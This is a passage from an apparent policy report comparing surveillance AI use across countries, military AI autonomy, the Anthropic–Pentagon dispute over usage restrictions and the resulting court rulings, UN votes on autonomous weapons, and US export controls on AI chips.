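The two studies seem to contradict each other because they asked different questions. Suppose China sold robots to 90 per cent of democracies and 90 per cent of autocracies, and surveillance cameras to 50 per cent of democracies and 70 per cent of autocracies. Unver and Ertan could correctly report that China sells to democracies and autocracies alike, and Beraja and colleagues could correctly report that autocracies are 20 percentage points more likely to buy its cameras. Unver and Ertan also studied high-technology AI products in general,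 whereas Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition and related systems, where a political motive is easier to see.

Income may explain part of what remains. Between 2010 and 2020, Chinese exports of AI and other high technology clustered in countries with lower income per person, while American ones clustered in richer countries with slightly weaker control over their territory. Beraja and colleagues controlled for the total size of the buyer's economy, but a country such as India can have a very large economy and a low income per person. They also compared regime type with 167 other national characteristics and found it among the strongest predictors of buying from China. But they tested these characteristics one at a time, so a poor autocracy might still be choosing Chinese cameras mainly because they are cheap.

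### How many governments have surveillance AI

Feldstein's index covers governments that use surveillance AI, whether they import it or buy it at home. His 2019 edition found it in 75 of 176 countries, including 51 per cent of liberal democracies, 41 per cent of electoral democracies, 41 per cent of electoral autocracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. By 2022 the total had risen to 97 of 179 countries, and 52 of those 97 were democracies. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) lists public facial recognition in 78 countries, smart policing in 69, smart-city platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38.

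Taken at face value, these numbers contradict the idea that surveillance AI is a tool of autocrats. But they probably understate its spread in closed countries, because Feldstein relied on public sources, which are more plentiful where the press is free and government tenders are open. His first index, in 2019, left out Belarus, Turkmenistan and Hungary for lack of verifiable data, so it can't be used to compare Hungary's purchases with those of Germany, an ally with a different political system.

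The index records only whether a country has a tool, so a pilot project in one city counts the same as a national network. It also doesn't distinguish lawful uses from unlawful ones, or systems that work from those that don't. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years.

Feldstein also found surveillance AI in 40 of the 50 countries that spend most on their armed forces. The threats these countries face might explain this, but so might the large economies and large police forces they also tend to have. Looking at what particular governments do with the tools, and who can stop those governments, helps show what difference the political system makes.

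### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir $30 million to build a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS. In September, ICE signed a facial-recognition contract with Clearview AI, which built its software from photographs scraped from social media. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists both dates. ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), agents have used the app while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

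*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that the facial recognition app played a large part in a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that led to about 4,000 arrests. According to an internal document cited by Vanderbilt Law School, people can't refuse a scan, and the government will keep all images, even those of American citizens, for 15 years.

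The legal basis is general. Immigration law lets officers question people about their right to be in the country, but Congress did not write it with face-scanning phones in mind. The specific safeguards came mostly from the executive branch, and several have since weakened:

- A 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, required testing for bias. The state of Illinois argues in a lawsuit, described by Biometric Update, that the department has rolled back its safeguards.
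- The last known DHS policy did not allow officers to act on a facial match alone, according to a letter that EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and other organisations sent to the department.
- Agencies are supposed to publish a privacy impact assessment, which sets out what a system collects and the risks. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* finds that ICE has sidelined these assessments by citing a 2025 presidential order to vet foreigners as thoroughly as possible.
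- An independent federal board reviews some surveillance programmes for their effect on privacy, but by December 2025 it had lost most of its members and could do little, as Biometric Update reported.

DHS told the *Washington Post* that Mobile Fortify is subject to formal privacy oversight and strict limits on data. The department has not published a policy for the app, despite requests from Congress.

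Outside checks have revealed much about ICE's surveillance. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times. In February, DHS's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, announced an audit of how the department protects biometric data. According to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), records from a Maine lawsuit show how ICE's files on individuals can feed into border screening. People who film ICE arrests allege in a Maine case that DHS used the app and other surveillance to intimidate them.

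None of this had stopped the expansion by the autumn. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Kimery (2026) found in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that by October ICE was using 12 AI applications and linking the databases of its separate divisions. A new contract with Hootsuite, a social media company, added AI monitoring of online posts, according to *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026).

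Whether this supports the political explanation depends on how one classifies the United States. Its current Polity score of 0 makes it an anocracy, well short of a democracy, so its surveillance of protesters is largely what the theory predicts. V-Dem still classifies it as a democracy, and under that classification the same facts count against the theory.

### Police cameras in Britain

British police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. When the Home Office opened a consultation on new rules in December 2025, no Act of Parliament dealt specifically with the technology. Police in England and Wales relied on their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law.

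The courts have enforced those limits at least once. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after passing its cameras while shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

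The ruling changed how the police use live facial recognition but did not reduce how much they use it. The judges had objected to the lack of clear rules, not to the cameras themselves, so South Wales Police were able to resume after rewriting their policies. British police forces scanned roughly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

Facial recognition has since spread to immigration control in Britain, as it has in the United States. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Britain's Immigration Enforcement set rules for its own deployments in October 2026, covering watchlists, accuracy thresholds and cooperation with the police. Published rules give someone like Bridges a standard to hold officers to, which people scanned with Mobile Fortify largely lack.

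### India's police systems

Delhi police acquired facial recognition in 2018 to find missing children. In December 2019 they used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and in 2020 to identify more than 1,100 people after deadly riots in the city. Feldstein cites routine use of the technology elsewhere in India in "sweep-and-search" operations, often in poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants.

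India has no law specifically on facial recognition. A 2022 act lets police take photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from people they arrest and keep the records for 75 years, but it does not clearly cover scanning a crowd. The main check is a 2017 Supreme Court judgment that made privacy a fundamental right. The judgment lets the state intrude on privacy only if a law allows it, the purpose is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate.

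Police forces bought the systems without waiting for a law that would meet this test. In 2022 S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad whom police had stopped and photographed in the street, challenged the technology in court. Parliament's 2023 data protection law is unlikely to help people like Masood much, because it lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds that include security and public order.

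India is hard to place in any study that sorts countries into two groups. It counts as a mature democracy in the trade study because it scored 9 out of 10 on Polity for most of the years covered, but V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy. Its courts can rule against the government, but a strong privacy ruling has so far done little to restrain the police.

### The limits in the EU AI Act

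The European Union has the most detailed legal limits on surveillance AI of any of the places compared here. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which mainly means live facial recognition. There are three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
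- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They also need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. The Act also bans building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did.

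The Act's rules are much looser when police search recorded footage, which it treats as "high-risk" rather than forbidden. Police must generally seek approval within 48 hours and must connect the search to a crime, a genuine threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moves the date to December 2027. In late 2026, the ban on live identification is in force but the Act's limits on searches of recorded footage are not, although data protection law applies to both.

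A wider gap is that the Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs the system. If the police then use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. But intelligence agencies rarely explain which of their systems fall under the exemption. Member states do most of the enforcement, and each can decide whether its public bodies pay fines.

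### Hungary and Poland under illiberal governments

Hungary tested these limits within weeks. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's parliamentary majority passed a law to ban Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The legal basis was explicit, unlike in Britain or India. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, unlike the crimes on the EU's list, so using real-time identification against marchers would break the Act. But if police identified people from recordings afterwards, they could argue that the Act's ban on real-time identification did not apply. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as real-time.

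No regulator or court settled the argument before the march on 28 June. Well over 100,000 people took part, and in July the police announced that they would not pursue the participants. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them more than the AI Act did, so people at a smaller protest may be less safe.

Poland's Law and Justice government, in power from 2015 to 2023, made its best-known use of facial recognition during the Covid-19 pandemic. From April 2020, emergency legislation required most people in quarantine to install an app that asked for selfies at unpredictable times. Software checked the face and location, and people who did not reply within 20 minutes could expect a police visit. The country's human rights commissioner raised concerns about personal data, but the programme continued until Poland abolished quarantine in 2022.

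*AI Policy in EU Illiberal Democracies* finds that both governments put the demands of industry first and deferred to large foreign corporations, despite talking about digital sovereignty. Both also neglected public consultation and the needs of scientists. Neither built its AI policy mainly around control. These priorities fit the economic explanation better than the political one, although weak consultation makes it easier to introduce a law like Hungary's at short notice.

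### What regime type changes

Regime type is a poor predictor of whether a government has surveillance AI. Rich democracies bought more of it than autocracies did, and American, British and Indian agencies have all scanned crowds or protesters. Alliances are no better a predictor on this evidence, since NATO members bought Chinese systems when the price was attractive. The political system does seem to affect when governments buy, because only autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

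A country's political system also affects the limits on surveillance, but less reliably than its democracy score would suggest. Much depends on who can remove a rule. ICE's safeguards were mostly executive policy, so a new administration could drop them without a vote in Congress. South Wales Police, by contrast, could not ignore the Court of Appeal, and Hungary could not repeal the EU's AI Act, though it could try to get around it. A democracy that lets surveillance agencies set their own limits may therefore lose those limits quickly after an election.

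The evidence is also biased in the other direction. The failures in Illinois, Cardiff and Hyderabad are public because people there could sue, and nobody in Xinjiang can bring a case like Bridges's. The long list of American lawsuits therefore does not show that the United States watches its people as closely as China does.

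## Who decides how far AI is used in war and intelligence

Armed forces use AI to sort photographs, recommend targets to an officer, and steer a drone into a tank after the drone's pilot has lost contact with it. Each use leaves a different part of a decision to software. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review most new designs.

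Other governments set different limits, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they had all the features on a list, including that nobody could stop them once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would change very little. The weapons that armies build and use are better evidence of a government's limits than its statements about what it opposes.

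### Do autocrats trust machines more than officers?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that autocrats have a special reason to want autonomous weapons. A ruler who doubts the army's loyalty could use them to fight with fewer soldiers and depend on fewer officers, which would leave fewer people in the army who could join a coup.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes what that distrust does to human armies. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training, insist that orders come from the top and discourage commanders from talking to one another. Saddam Hussein ran the Iraqi army this way early in the war with Iran, and it fought badly. Late in the war he relaxed the restrictions on some units, which then fought much better. An autocrat with reliable autonomous weapons might hope to avoid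 choosing between a loyal army and a competent one.

The same fear could also make an autocrat avoid delegation. A ruler who won't let a colonel move a battalion without permission may not let software choose the battalion's targets. The engineers who update the software also become possible traitors. Soviet leaders faced an extreme version of this choice when their engineers considered a system that would launch nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

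If rulers' distrust of their officers outweighs their fear of losing control, autocracies should be the first to field weapons that pick their own targets, especially after a coup attempt or a mutiny. If the fear is stronger, they should spend on AI that keeps headquarters informed and leave firing decisions near the top. Some weapons fit either prediction, such as a drone that flies to coordinates chosen in the capital, which bypasses the officers without taking any power from the ruler.

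Talmadge's cases also suggest that how much a government delegates may depend more on whether its leaders fear a coup than on whether it is a democracy. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and let their officers train hard and improvise, so a secure autocracy might delegate about as much as a democracy does.

### Israel and Ukraine

The Israeli army uses software to find targets in Gaza faster than analysts could. A system called the Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and another, Lavender, rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects and the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied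 using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Since an officer approves each strike, these are not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. If the officers' account is right, though, approval was close to a formality, and the software had more influence over who died than software has in many weapons that meet the definition.

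In Ukraine, most of the AI in attack drones guides the last part of the flight. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software follows that image for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A person still chooses the target in these systems, but the maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone had carried out attacks without an operator, on a small scale.

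Both governments won power in competitive elections, although Ukraine postponed the elections due in 2024 because of martial law. Neither had much reason to fear its own officers, so distrust of the army can't explain why they delegated so much. Courts and newspapers did little to slow them down, though a free press is the main reason outsiders know about Lavender.

### Russia and China

Russian drones have developed in much the same direction because Ukraine jams them too. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian officials have captured examples to examine, but they also have an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming.

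The war in Ukraine offers a rough test of the argument that autocrats turn to machines because they distrust their soldiers. If the argument is right, Russia should have moved faster than Ukraine after the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and marched towards Moscow in June 2023. But Ukraine set up a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers explain the timing better.

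China meets all the conditions for Horowitz's argument. Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, whom the party expelled in October 2025. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation or make decisions by themselves, and Chinese strategists often present AI as a remedy.

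Their remedy is mostly AI that advises commanders rather than replacing them. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI, in which defence experts worried that the army lacked good data and testing, and that unreliable systems could escalate a crisis. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among the Chinese military's purchases in 2020, for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment will fail.

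This evidence supports fear of losing control as an explanation slightly more than distrust of officers. It is still weak, because public notices omit secret contracts and China has not fought a major war since 1979. A Chinese army under heavy jamming might delegate as much as the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

In these four countries, threat therefore explains the use of AI better than regime type does, at least for weapons at the front. The three at war delegated the most to AI, whatever their political systems. But war also brings money, data and constant testing, so the effect of danger is hard to separate from the effect of better technology. Neither explains the American case very well, because the United States has been loosening its rules without facing anything like Ukraine's danger.

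### The Pentagon's new rules

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and treats military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models not fully doing what people intend. The military should receive new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

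The strategy starts seven projects. One, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology firms together to test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. The strategy also gives the department 180 days to make every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

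President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

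NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance and says that AI use must respect civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses these promises as lip service. They add little to existing law, which already banned unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also cancelled its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had listed prohibited uses such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Those limits were only executive policy, as were ICE's safeguards on facial recognition.

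On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, partly because his department was buying technology too slowly (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is still taking shape, and guidance on organising it was issued two months after the announcement (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

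### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it couldn't check whether the military followed these limits. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

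That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

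At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

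The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the military was still relying on Claude in March for the bombing campaign in Iran. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

### The arguments on each side

Hegseth mainly argued that the president and the military answer to voters, and that a company that decides which lawful operations its product may support has "veto power" over those operations. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, and the two exclusions were an example.

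The Pentagon also argued that Claude might fail mid-operation. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

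Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else and repeatedly offered to help it switch, but objected to the punishment. It also said it could not reach or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary.

The claim about authority is the Pentagon's stronger argument, but it only justifies ending the contract. Sabotage would justify a wider ban, but the Pentagon's own conduct weakens that claim. The Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a danger or to force the company to keep supplying Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

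### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and in Washington over the other, because Congress had assigned cases under the newer law to the Washington appeals court.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
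| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Early ruling | March 2026: temporarily blocked | April 2026: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes. Before the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

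Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, held that the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

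Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the government's demands or risk becoming a national security threat.

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. On free speech, however, the judges looked at much the same events and reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth had acted.

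On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief supporting the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

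### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract excerpt it published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but says they will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes the department policy, so it could relax this limit by rewriting Directive 3000.09. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier.

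Anthropic's refusal did not restrain the military for long, because other suppliers were available. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. American institutions gave the company some protection, in that it could refuse in public, sue and win in one court, and keep selling to everyone else, but they did much less to protect the two limits it had asked for.

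### What a Chinese company could do

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to give the armed forces access to civilian technology, research and firms. It works largely through contracts and subsidies. A 2025 CSET study of Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership, and most of these presumably sought the work willingly.

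A Chinese company that objected would have little legal protection. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. The law is vague about what officials can demand, and there is no public record of a Chinese AI developer resisting such a demand. Courts would probably refuse to hear a lawsuit like Anthropic's, because China's Administrative Litigation Law bars them from accepting cases about acts of state in national defence. Public criticism is also risky. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

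Chinese companies sometimes announce limits on the military use of their products. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it opposed the use of its products in combat. Unitree, which makes walking robots, signed an open letter that year against arming them. But in 2024 Chinese soldiers took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia, and the robot looked very much like a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. A buyer can easily get round such a policy by going through a dealer.

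Developers of open-weight models have even less control, wherever they are based, because an army can run a copy without asking them. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. In 2025, the Chinese military issued tenders for systems based on DeepSeek.

The two governments therefore want similar things from their AI companies. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a private firm, much as Article 7 allows Chinese officials to do. The political system matters more after a company refuses. Judges examined Hegseth's reasons, and the department had to hand over its emails and memos, whereas a similar dispute in China would probably stay secret.

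### How states voted

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It expressed concern and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, so voting for it committed states to very little. The same year the US State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it pledge to follow international law, test their systems and be able to switch them off, but the declaration is not binding and allows autonomous weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

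| State | Regime type (V-Dem, 2025) | Defence pact with the United States | UN vote, 2023 | Endorsed US declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Liberal democracy | Yes | For | Yes |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | Yes | For | Yes |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Yes | For | Yes |
| Türkiye | Electoral autocracy | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | No | Abstained | Yes |
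| India | Electoral autocracy | No | Against | No |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | No | Against | No |
| China | Closed autocracy | No | Abstained | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | No | Abstained | No |

Ties to the United States predict well which countries endorsed the declaration. Hungary and Türkiye, despite their political systems, signed along with Germany, and so did Israel, a close partner without a defense pact. This is partly because the American government wrote the declaration and asked its allies and partners to sign.

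Whether a state makes or uses advanced weapons predicts its UN vote better than its alliances or regime type do. V-Dem counts only about 90 democracies, so dozens of the 152 states in favour must have been autocracies. Several of the states that abstained or voted against, including Russia, Israel, India, Türkiye and China, were making or using advanced drones and other weapons that the resolution might eventually lead to limits on.

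The American position changed in 2025, when the United States voted with Russia against a new resolution on autonomous weapons. Most NATO members continued to vote in favour. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China did not sign.

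## How access to American chips shapes programmes in the Gulf, India and Russia

Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and foreign buyers may also need the American government's permission. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India and Russia all lack the factories to make such chips, so American decisions limit what their AI programmes can do. If the American government chose customers by political system, it would supply India and refuse the three autocracies, whereas a choice based on security ties would lead it to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which host American forces, and refuse Russia.

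### What the United States controls

The controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. They also cover foreign-made chips if the manufacturer uses American tools or software, as TSMC does in Taiwan. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which in simplified form is:

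*TPP* = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones that pack a lot of processing into a small area. The 2022 rule also considered how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for China that were slower only at exchanging data. BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later.

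Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, D:4 countries that raise concerns about missiles, and D:5 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. A sale of chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country needs a licence even if the chips are for a data centre abroad. That rule dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

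The seller applies for the licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse it, grant it or grant it with conditions. Microsoft's 2024 licence for a data centre in the UAE required it to keep out staff from countries under American arms embargoes. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced conditions for some chips bound for China, including independent testing, checks on customers and a cap of half the volume sold in the United States.

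### From three tiers to the rules of November 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced American AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, and embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. The rest faced limits, which for most came to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s each over three years without special approval. This middle tier included India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as well as Poland and Estonia, which are both democracies and NATO members.

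The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the research firm Kharon, one reason was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nothing replaced it for the next 18 months. BIS still required licences for sales to the D groups and to Chinese-owned companies, but not for most other sales.

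The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence in three situations:

- The buyer is in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. Russia and Saudi Arabia are both covered.
- The buyer is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be passed on to China. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the seller reports the sale.
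- The seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is the processing power of about 760 H100s.

The last of these closes a large gap, because a Chinese developer that couldn't import chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

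### What G42 gave up and what it received

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. G42 used to buy Huawei equipment and own shares in Chinese technology companies. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024 on strict terms, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the same year. G42 could still use Chinese software that anyone can download. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, was a modified version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

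The promises grew much larger when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States, with G42 leading the construction. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American companies. Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

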